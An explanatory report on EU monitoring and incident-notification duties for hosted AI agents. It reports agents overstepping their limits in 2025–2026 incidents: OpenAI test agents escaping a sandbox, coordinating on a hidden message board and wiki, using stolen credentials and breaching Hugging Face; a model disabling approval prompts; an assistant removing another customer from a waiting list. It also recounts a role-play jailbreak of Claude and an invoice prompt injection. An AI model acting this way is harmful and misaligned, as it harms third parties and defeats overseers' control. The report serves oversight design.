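# Monitoring and Incident Notification Duties for Providers of Hosted AI Agents

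## What is a hosted AI agent, and who can see what it does?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. A hosted agent runs on infrastructure that a provider operates, not on the user's own machines. Two kinds of legal duty apply to these providers. A monitoring duty requires them to watch what their agents do, and a notification duty requires them to tell others when something goes wrong, whether regulators, customers or outsiders whose systems an agent has reached.

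The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were widely used, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act does not define agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), regard the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They distinguish agents by function. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, takes intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. In their view, tool calling is the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

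### One task, from instruction to payment

Bookkeeping is one of the nine common categories of agent that Nannini and colleagues list. Suppose a firm subscribes to a hosted bookkeeping agent, and at the end of the month an employee types an instruction to match supplier invoices to the firm's purchase orders and pay the ones that agree. The instruction opens a session, which is one continuous run of the agent on a task, from first instruction to end.

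The agent fetches the invoices from the firm's document store and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number from each PDF. It then looks up each invoice's purchase order in the accounting software. One invoice matches its order, so the agent instructs the bank to pay. Another exceeds its order by €300, so the agent sends it to a manager for approval. It also writes a note to its memory that this supplier bills freight separately, so that it won't need to ask next month. After processing all the invoices, it produces a report and the session ends.

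Each request the agent makes to an outside function (the document search, the lookup, the payment) is a tool call. To make one, the model produces text that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as an account number and a sum. The provider's software reads that text, checks it against the agent's permissions, sends the request under the firm's credentials and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. The model therefore never contacts the bank directly. The trace is the ordered record of instructions, tool calls, results, memory changes and messages.

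### The parties and their views of the session

Five parties can take part in such a session or be affected by it. The developer trained the underlying model. The provider runs the agent, including the software that turns the model's text into real requests. The customer is the firm with the invoices. Tool operators run the services that the agent calls, here the accounting-software company and the bank. An affected third party is not party to the contract. For example, while looking for a missing delivery note, the agent might follow a link in an old email into a supplier's file store and open folders that belong to the supplier's other buyers. The supplier and those buyers would then be affected third parties, though they may have no relationship with the provider.

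EU law uses some of the same words differently. Under the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The firm with the invoices is therefore a deployer, and the company that trained the model is a provider of the model, not of the agent. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, and different legal entities may be responsible for them.

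One company often fills several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops, hosts and offers ChatGPT. By contrast, Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosted it on Azure. The company that builds the application and the company that hosts the model both receive users' data, but users and application builders often expect the host to respect their privacy. The host may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring.

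With developer, provider and customer as separate organisations, the usual position in the invoice example is as follows.

| Party | What it can see of the session | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text that enters and leaves the model, if it also hosts the model; otherwise nothing | The provider's access to a model it hosts, and with it the work of all the provider's customers |
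| Provider | The whole trace, up to the point where a request leaves for an outside service | A single tool call, one session, or every session |
| Customer | Its instruction, the approvals that reach its staff, its own accounts, and as much of the trace as the provider shows it | The session; any step that needs its approval; the credentials it lent to the agent |
| Tool operator | The requests that reach its own service, without the reasons for them | Those requests, or the credentials behind them |
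| Affected third party | Traffic on its own systems, often with no sign that an agent caused it | Access to its own systems |

No row in the table covers the whole event. The provider has the fullest view of the agent, but it sees a payment only as a request sent and a reply received. The bank sees money leave an account under valid credentials and cannot tell that the invoice was forged. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same difficulty at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank were willing to pay for complete logs, it would find the data spread over several actors who do not share them. Knowledge is scattered too. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model developers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies that build and use agents know the setting in which they work. They add that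 a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when its model is combined with particular tools.

### Customers' sessions, internal use and tests

The invoice agent worked for a paying customer. Providers also run agents internally, to write code or manage their own systems, and developers run them in tests. The software may be identical in each case, but different people are in a position to notice a fault, and different laws apply.

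In a customer's session, the data belong to the customer and its suppliers, and the customer has its own reasons to check the result. When a provider uses an agent internally, it is its own customer, so there is no outside client to complain. Srikumar and Nguyen mention such a case at Meta in March 2026, when an agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An agent used internally can still fall under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union.

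In a test, which involves no customer, the developer or an outside evaluator gives the agent an artificial task to find out what it can do, and may remove safeguards that a customer's session would have. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems. Those incidents began in the companies' own tests, so they are poor evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. But the owner of the external system suffers the same intrusion whether the agent was being tested or working for a customer.

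The law is less settled for tests than for ordinary use. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The wording does not make clear whether the exemption covers a test that its organisers meant to isolate but that reached a third party's servers.

### Why notification depends on monitoring

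Monitoring is a continuous internal process. The provider collects traces, looks for activity that is unexpected for the task (such as a payment to an account that appears on no invoice), and intervenes if necessary. The provider notifies outside parties only after a type of event defined by law or contract occurs.

The AI Act treats monitoring and incident reporting as separate obligations. Article 17(1) requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes both a post-market monitoring system, for collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. Article 26(5) gives their customers, called deployers, a shorter set of similar duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor a high-risk system based on its instructions for use. If they identify a serious incident,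 they must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A provider can only report incidents it knows about. Many legal deadlines also run from awareness, the point at which the law treats an organisation as knowing of an incident, so they tend to start later, or never, for a provider that monitors less carefully. A notification duty without a monitoring duty therefore gives some advantage to inattentive providers. Even a provider that learns of an incident from someone else, such as a supplier who has found strange entries in its server logs, needs its own records to identify which session was responsible, what the agent read or changed, and whether other sessions did the same.

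### What a trace should record

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what an investigator would need after an attack on an agent. Their list includes the messages between user and agent, the text the model generates while reasoning, and all data read or written, with the origin of anything that came from outside. It also includes each tool call with its arguments and response, the identity under which the agent acted, and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that began the task. When several agents share the work, the list also includes their messages to one another.

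This much detail can matter when an agent has memory. Suppose the invoice agent receives a forged email in January saying that a supplier has changed banks, and it stores the new account number. It then pays that account for months. Each payment looks regular on its own because it matches an order and goes to the account on file. Anyone trying to explain the loss would need the January memory entry and a record of the email it came from.

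Several items on the list cover both the agent's design and what happened in the event, such as how much autonomy the agent was allowed and how much it exercised, or which tools it could use and which it did. For example, an invoice agent may be designed to require a manager's approval above a certain sum, but the manager may have switched on automatic approval for the holidays. An investigator who had only the design documents would look for the manager's decision on a payment that was approved automatically.

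Storing and processing a record of this kind is expensive, and keeping everything is in tension with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, so they want tamper-resistant storage. They also note that unsynchronised clocks on different machines may make the order of events unclear. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call across a large deployment. They advise companies to record less, with more intensive monitoring where the stakes are higher, and call for a shared format that would show which model ran, which tools it invoked and what data it accessed.

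The two recommendations conflict most over reasoning text, which is bulky, and less over calls that change something outside the agent. A payment instruction, for example, takes up little space, and a provider that discards it loses its most direct evidence of what the agent did.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act calls such records logs. Article 12, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's post-market monitoring, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

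Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Most of a hosted agent's log is on the provider's servers, so the customer may have to keep little more than what it has exported. A competent authority can obtain access to the provider's logs on a reasoned request. Providers must keep technical documentation longer, for ten years, under Article 18.

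Pustozerova and colleagues criticise these articles for not prescribing specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. For example, a provider that kept logs only for the minimum period could lawfully have deleted the entry for January's forged email by August. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but these details would help little with an agent that pays invoices.

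*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on workflows that people and AI systems share, raises a further objection. It argues that even logs with tool calls, model versions and errors fall short of what Article 12 requires in high-risk uses, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which a list of system events does not capture.

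The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which could supply the missing fields and so answer part of the criticism. Nannini and colleagues name two relevant drafts: prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of that year. Pustozerova and colleagues also expect some providers to log more than the law requires, in their own interest.

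All three articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk either under the EU product-safety legislation listed in Annex I of the Act or because its intended use falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues classify finance agents as high-risk if they deal with creditworthiness, but Annex III limits this to the creditworthiness of natural persons and makes an exception for fraud detection. Annex III does not list invoice reconciliation, so an agent that matches invoices and flags suspicious ones is not high-risk. If the firm also lets the agent decide which sole traders may buy on credit, the agent probably becomes high-risk. A customer that gives an agent such a new purpose takes over the legal role of provider.

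General-purpose agents are harder to classify because providers don't sell them for a specific task. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and contract. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a hosted agent sold for any kind of office work could be high-risk by default.

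Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not yet oblige any provider of a hosted agent, or any of its customers, to keep a trace. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these logging duties to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

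## How quickly were the incidents of 2025 and 2026 detected and disclosed?

The AI Act's logging duties did not yet apply when the incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened, so their timelines come from records companies kept for their own purposes and what they later chose to publish. A full timeline has five dates: the agent's first unauthorised act, its detection, the notice to those affected, the notice to authorities, and publication. The first date is often missing, and the detection date depends on who was looking, because a provider, a victim and an outsider may notice the same event weeks apart.

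### An espionage campaign in customers' accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that used accounts for Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. This is the main documented case in which the agents were working for customers, who in this case were the attackers.

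The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. It also kept track of the whole operation and carried results from one session to the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself, so a monitor that checked one request at a time would have had little to flag. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second in its public notice of 13 November, and corrected the figure the next day.

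Anthropic gives no date for the group's first request, so nobody outside the company can tell how long detection took. The report says only that the pretence let the group go unnoticed for long enough to launch its campaign. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published the report about two months after detection.

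Ten days was a long time for an operation this fast. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target, gain entry and explore the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. Copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours. Banning an account stops further requests but does not remove what an attacker has left in a victim's network, and Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. The date of the notice therefore mattered more to those victims than the date of the ban. Anthropic says it informed affected organisations "as appropriate", but does not say how many or when.

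The company used the ten days to establish how far the operation had gone. It had some reason to check before warning anyone, because Claude had often overstated its results, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. A provider that believed such claims would have warned organisations that nobody had breached. The risk of false warnings is a reason to verify a claim of theft, but a weaker reason to delay a short warning to an organisation whose systems an agent has plainly been probing.

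The GTG-1002 case also differs slightly from one involving a hosted agent in the strict sense, because the group ran the coordinating software itself. Anthropic notes that it could see only the use of Claude. It hosted the model beneath the group's agent, so it lacked the view of the whole trace that an agent's provider would have.

### Early signals at OpenAI

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were trying to get the solutions to their test tasks and had inferred that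 Hugging Face might hold them.

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem well before the break-in, according to the technical report the company published on 26 August. The agents obtained software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and many agents shared one login. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. Around the same time, about 46 days before the break-in, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access.

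Also on 26 May, other agents found the credentials of six Hugging Face users exposed on the web. They used these credentials to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay there for their own traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, but it was still unauthorised use of other people's accounts at the same company. The detailed chronology in OpenAI's report lists no notice to Hugging Face about it.

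A security monitor raised an alert on 27 June, after agents had scanned the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then, agents had held administrator rights in Artifactory for a day.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time responders recognised an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

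OpenAI told JFrog about a software flaw within about a day of finding the compromise, but it did not recognise the agents' cooperation as a separate incident. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know of the message board at that point, or did not see its significance, although the responders of 27 June had already described the board. OpenAI had enough data to see the problem, but its staff did not interpret the data or pass them on well enough. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (actions that depart from what the developer intended) to its existing response plan.

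### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sources date the start of the intrusion differently. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data to the early morning of 11 July, and the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers to that afternoon. The earlier date appears to include preparatory activity, so 11 July is the better starting point for measuring the time from harm to detection. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in a single server process to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

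Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and correlating several of them revealed the compromise. The notice, published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", which would normally mean Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on 11 July. Either way, it took at most four days to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, this change may mean that an alert went unread for a time.

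To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. In its published notice, Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used.

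OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relays a chronology from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference that dates this contact to 16 July. On either date, neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had caused the breach.

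At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests inside its own research network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI initially saw no link between them. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, which identified the source of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

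The notice to Hugging Face came nine days after the compromise ("roughly ten" according to press reports) and 55 days after OpenAI's staff first observed disallowed internet access. Every alert OpenAI described concerned its own network. Hugging Face itself detected the attack on its systems, and OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if other agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

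OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to examine the agents' conduct, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their work therefore supports the account of the break-in, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for the signals of May and June and the response of 19 and 20 July.

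### The German wiki

While agents were using Artifactory as a message board inside OpenAI, others were using DseWiki for the same purpose. DseWiki is a public, largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test there. The researchers who found the activity attribute 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July 2026 to 3,103 agents. Reuters, which saw their report before publication, puts the number of edits at more than 15,000.

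The agents made their 11 May test edits on a different site, UseModWiki. They began posting to DseWiki on 24 May, according to Willison's summary of the researchers' report. The activity on DseWiki therefore lasted about 39 days.

A moderator of the site was the first person known to react. In June the moderator began deleting the agents' pages, and the agents made backup copies. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing Reuters, reports that on 19 June one agent warned that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and named a page to use if the current one was deleted. The moderator had therefore noticed unwanted edits within 26 days of the first post, but deleting pages is a routine response to spam and does not show that the moderator understood what was producing them.

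Outside researchers linked the posts to OpenAI in late August, about three months after the first ones appeared. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found that about half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the site. This evidence was circumstantial, because anyone can choose such a username and Azure has many other customers. By 5 September, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites, according to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*.

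The date OpenAI found out is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reports that the editing stopped abruptly after visits tied to OpenAI. The researchers infer from this that OpenAI staff knew. If they are right, OpenAI knew by about 2 July, some two months before the story became public. Reuters' sources say only that officials learned of the episode weeks before it appeared in the press. OpenAI has not published a date. The researchers' inference is reasonable, but it does not show who in the company knew or what they understood.

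OpenAI has given several explanations for its silence. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident. This does not explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere. The company also said it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, and it denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

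OpenAI later said that it had treated the episode as research misalignment, not a conventional security incident, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases. The classification matters whether or not any law required a report, because security teams usually have procedures for informing outsiders, while a research team that studies unexpected behaviour may have none. OpenAI also disputes that the agents hacked the wiki, and the fact that anyone may edit the site gives its position some support, but Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt. Under either description, a notice would have been useful to the moderator who spent June deleting pages.

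Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, Axios reported on 10 September. All these discoveries were possible only because the agents had written on public pages. Agents that enter a company's private file store leave no public trace, so only the company or the provider could detect them.

### Medicare, Anthropic's review and Google's test

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI informed Australia 84 days later, on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. Press accounts differ on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it found out in June, it detected the access quickly but took more than two months to report it. If it found out only in September, while reviewing old records, its monitoring missed the access for months, but it gave notice promptly. Using a public mailbox may also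 have added to the delay, because whoever handles general enquiries would see the message before anyone responsible for security.

Anthropic systematically reviewed 141,006 runs from its own past tests and found three incidents. These figures do not give a reliable rate, because one incident can involve several runs and the review could count only what its method could detect. The review does show that a company can find incidents in stored traces that it missed when they happened. For incidents found this way, the time between act and detection depends largely on when the company decides to look.

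In May 2026, Google had an incident during a test of its Gemini model. Press accounts differ on when Google learned of it, so any figure for how quickly the incident was detected would be a guess.

### What the cases can show about customers' sessions

OpenAI argues that its test incidents are weak evidence about its commercial services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have, and most used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. Some also had far more reasoning time than any OpenAI product allows, and agents that could work longer were more likely to use the message board. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

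After the break-in, OpenAI also tested its production safeguards. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products reduced a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A second model, which reviews risky tool calls in the Codex programming agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions that OpenAI checked. These results suggest that customers' sessions are safer, but they are preliminary, come from the company whose products are in question, and concern an attack whose features it already knew. Even a reduction of that size may leave some cases in a service with very many sessions. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, although the model was running with reduced safeguards at the time.

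Some of the earliest misconduct arose in tasks that resemble ordinary work. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to break through Artifactory to reach them. The agent on 12 May lacked a database file. A customer's bookkeeping agent that cannot find a delivery note faces the same kind of obstacle. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round such obstacles by unintended means, and a habit learned in training can carry over into a released model. Providers therefore have a reason to watch customers' agents when a tool or file is unavailable.

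The tests are more informative about the organisations that agents reach. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the tests. It could not identify the source from its own logs, and learned it only when the two companies compared credentials. A victim of a customer's hosted agent would face much the same difficulty. The agent's provider would also have to work out whether the customer had ordered the intrusion, as in GTG-1002, or did not know about it.

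GTG-1002 remains the best evidence on incidents in customers' own sessions. It shows that a provider can detect misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests, and that it can ban accounts and warn victims within ten days. It provides no information about campaigns that Anthropic may have missed. It also doesn't cover accidents, in which an honest customer's agent goes wrong. The customer might notice such an accident first and would have every reason to complain, but no comparably detailed timeline of one exists.

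### The intervals in days

The counts below start from the first act, with two exceptions. The GTG-1002 counts start from detection, taken as 15 September 2025, because Anthropic gives no earlier date. The DseWiki counts start from the first posts on that site, on 24 May 2026. Hugging Face has two rows because the victim and the developer detected different things. A dash marks an interval for which the accounts conflict or give no date.

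| Case and starting date | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, from detection (15 September 2025) | Start of count, by Anthropic | 0–10 | 0–10 | 59 |
| DseWiki (24 May 2026) | At most 26, by a moderator; about 90–100, by outside researchers | — | — | At most 104 |
| Medicare portal (18 June 2026) | — | 84 | 84, by the same email | — |
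| Hugging Face, the victim's own response (11 July 2026) | 0–4, by Hugging Face | At most 5, by its public notice | At most 5 | 5 |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's response (11 July 2026) | 8, by an alert about OpenAI's own network | 9 | — | 10 |

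## Which anomalies in a session should a provider watch for?

OpenAI's staff saw agents sharing a message board and reaching the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not act on these signs in time. An anomaly is activity that is unexpected given the task, the permissions or past use. Most anomalies are harmless. To identify the harmful ones, a provider needs a record of the activity, a normal pattern to compare it with, and some knowledge of the innocent explanations. The table applies this to eight anomalies, using the bookkeeping agent as the example.

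| Anomaly | Record needed | Normal pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call outside the granted permissions | Every call, including refused ones, and the permissions in force at that moment | What the customer allowed for this task | The customer has just withdrawn a permission, and the agent still has the old list of tools |
| Data access unusual in volume, kind or time | Each read, with its size, type of data and time | Earlier sessions on the same task | Year-end accounts or an audit |
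| Credentials the task did not supply | The identity behind each call and the origin of the credential | The credentials issued for the session | An administrator replaced an expired key halfway through |
| Connection to an unexpected outside address | Destination and size of each outgoing request | Addresses used in the customer's earlier sessions | A supplier has moved its invoices to a new portal |
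| Change to memory or to the agent's own settings | Old and new content, and the source of the change | The kinds of note the agent usually stores; the settings the provider fixed | The supplier really has changed banks |
| Creation of accounts or further agents | Each creation, with the parent session and the rights passed on | The number and rights of helpers that the design allows | The agent has split a large batch of invoices |
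| Messages between agents that should be separate | Messages, and writes to any storage that several sessions can read | The channels the provider approved | Two agents share a file of supplier notes at the customer's request |
| Interference with logs | A copy of the log that the agent cannot alter | An unbroken sequence of entries | Routine deletion of old files, or a full disk |

A single refused tool call means little, because agents often try tools they don't have. Repeated refusals are more informative. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, which covers agents hosted on Google's servers, lists a detector for an agent that keeps triggering permission errors across several methods and services. The provider also needs to know which permissions applied when the call ran. The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United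 Kingdom warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

A session can be unusual in how much data the agent opens, what kind of data it opens, or when it runs. For example, an invoice agent that usually opens 200 invoices a month might open 20,000, or it might open the payroll folder. Timing is weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee, since agents can work at any hour, but a 3 a.m. session is still odd if the customer has always started sessions by hand during office hours.

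Agents in OpenAI's tests used credentials they had found on the web. Google's detectors flag commands that search for private keys or passwords, as well as agent accounts that generate access tokens for other accounts. Google rates most of the token findings as low severity by default, presumably because administrators sometimes have good reason to generate such tokens. The agencies point out that if an outsider steals the agent's own key, the thief's calls carry a trusted identity, and detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss the theft until somebody confirms an anomaly by other means. Other possible signs, drawn from a list of Google Cloud detectors for general AI threats, include a long-dormant account becoming active or a service being used from a new location.

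A provider's record of outside connections doesn't include those a tool makes itself. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), which examines the standard through which many agents connect to tools, mentions an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. An agent's trace would probably have shown an ordinary email to an ordinary recipient.

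The forged bank details showed why a memory record needs to include its source. Besides deliberate poisoning, an addendum to the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's AI standard for government lists duplicated, stale and leaked memory as faults. For example, a stale note that a supplier bills freight separately could lead the agent to accept a charge that the supplier has since dropped.

Agents may change their settings and create helpers in one step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that needed a project-management tool and launched a second session of OpenAI's programming agent to reach it. The model started that session with approval prompts switched off, which the task did not require. Many agents create helpers by design, so a helper with more rights than its parent is a stronger signal than the number of helpers.

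Agents that should be separate can communicate without a chat function, as they did in 2026 through a package service and a public wiki. A provider that recorded only the official message channel would miss such an exchange, but flagging every shared file would interrupt much ordinary cooperation.

As an example of log deletion, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow the deletion, even though the request comes from outside the IT group. Logs may also be lost by accident. OpenAI's model once tried to clear some stuck processes with a command that timed out. If the command had run, it would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, including any that kept logs.

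### Why permitted steps can add up to a breach

Suppose a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account and sends the firm an invoice for €480. A line in small print asks the recipient to send a list of open purchase orders, with supplier bank details, to the address below "for reconciliation". The agent opens the invoice, as its job requires. It exports the open orders, which it consults every month, and looks up the suppliers' account numbers, which it needs to pay them. It then puts the data in a spreadsheet and emails it to the address on the invoice, as it does when it queries an amount.

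The customer has allowed each of these steps, so checking each call separately would not stop any of them. But the criminal now knows what the firm has ordered, from whom and at what price, which is enough to forge the next invoices.

This is possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally, a combination that Errico and colleagues call the "lethal trifecta", using a term from the programmer Simon Willison. Most useful office agents meet all three conditions. The provider can detect the breach only by looking at how the steps relate. The instruction came from an invoice, not from the employee, and data about many suppliers went to one of them. To see this, the provider needs a trace that records the origin of each piece of text as well as the calls. A rule against sending one supplier's data to another would also have stopped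 the email, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

The agencies' guidance contains a similar scenario with a procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's broad rights, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent is a trusted user.

Such sequences can occur without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report of 10 August about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and, without the user's approval, removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. The booking system apparently accepted the requests. This is one of the few published accidents from ordinary use, and it affected a third party, the customer who lost the place.

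### Four methods of detection

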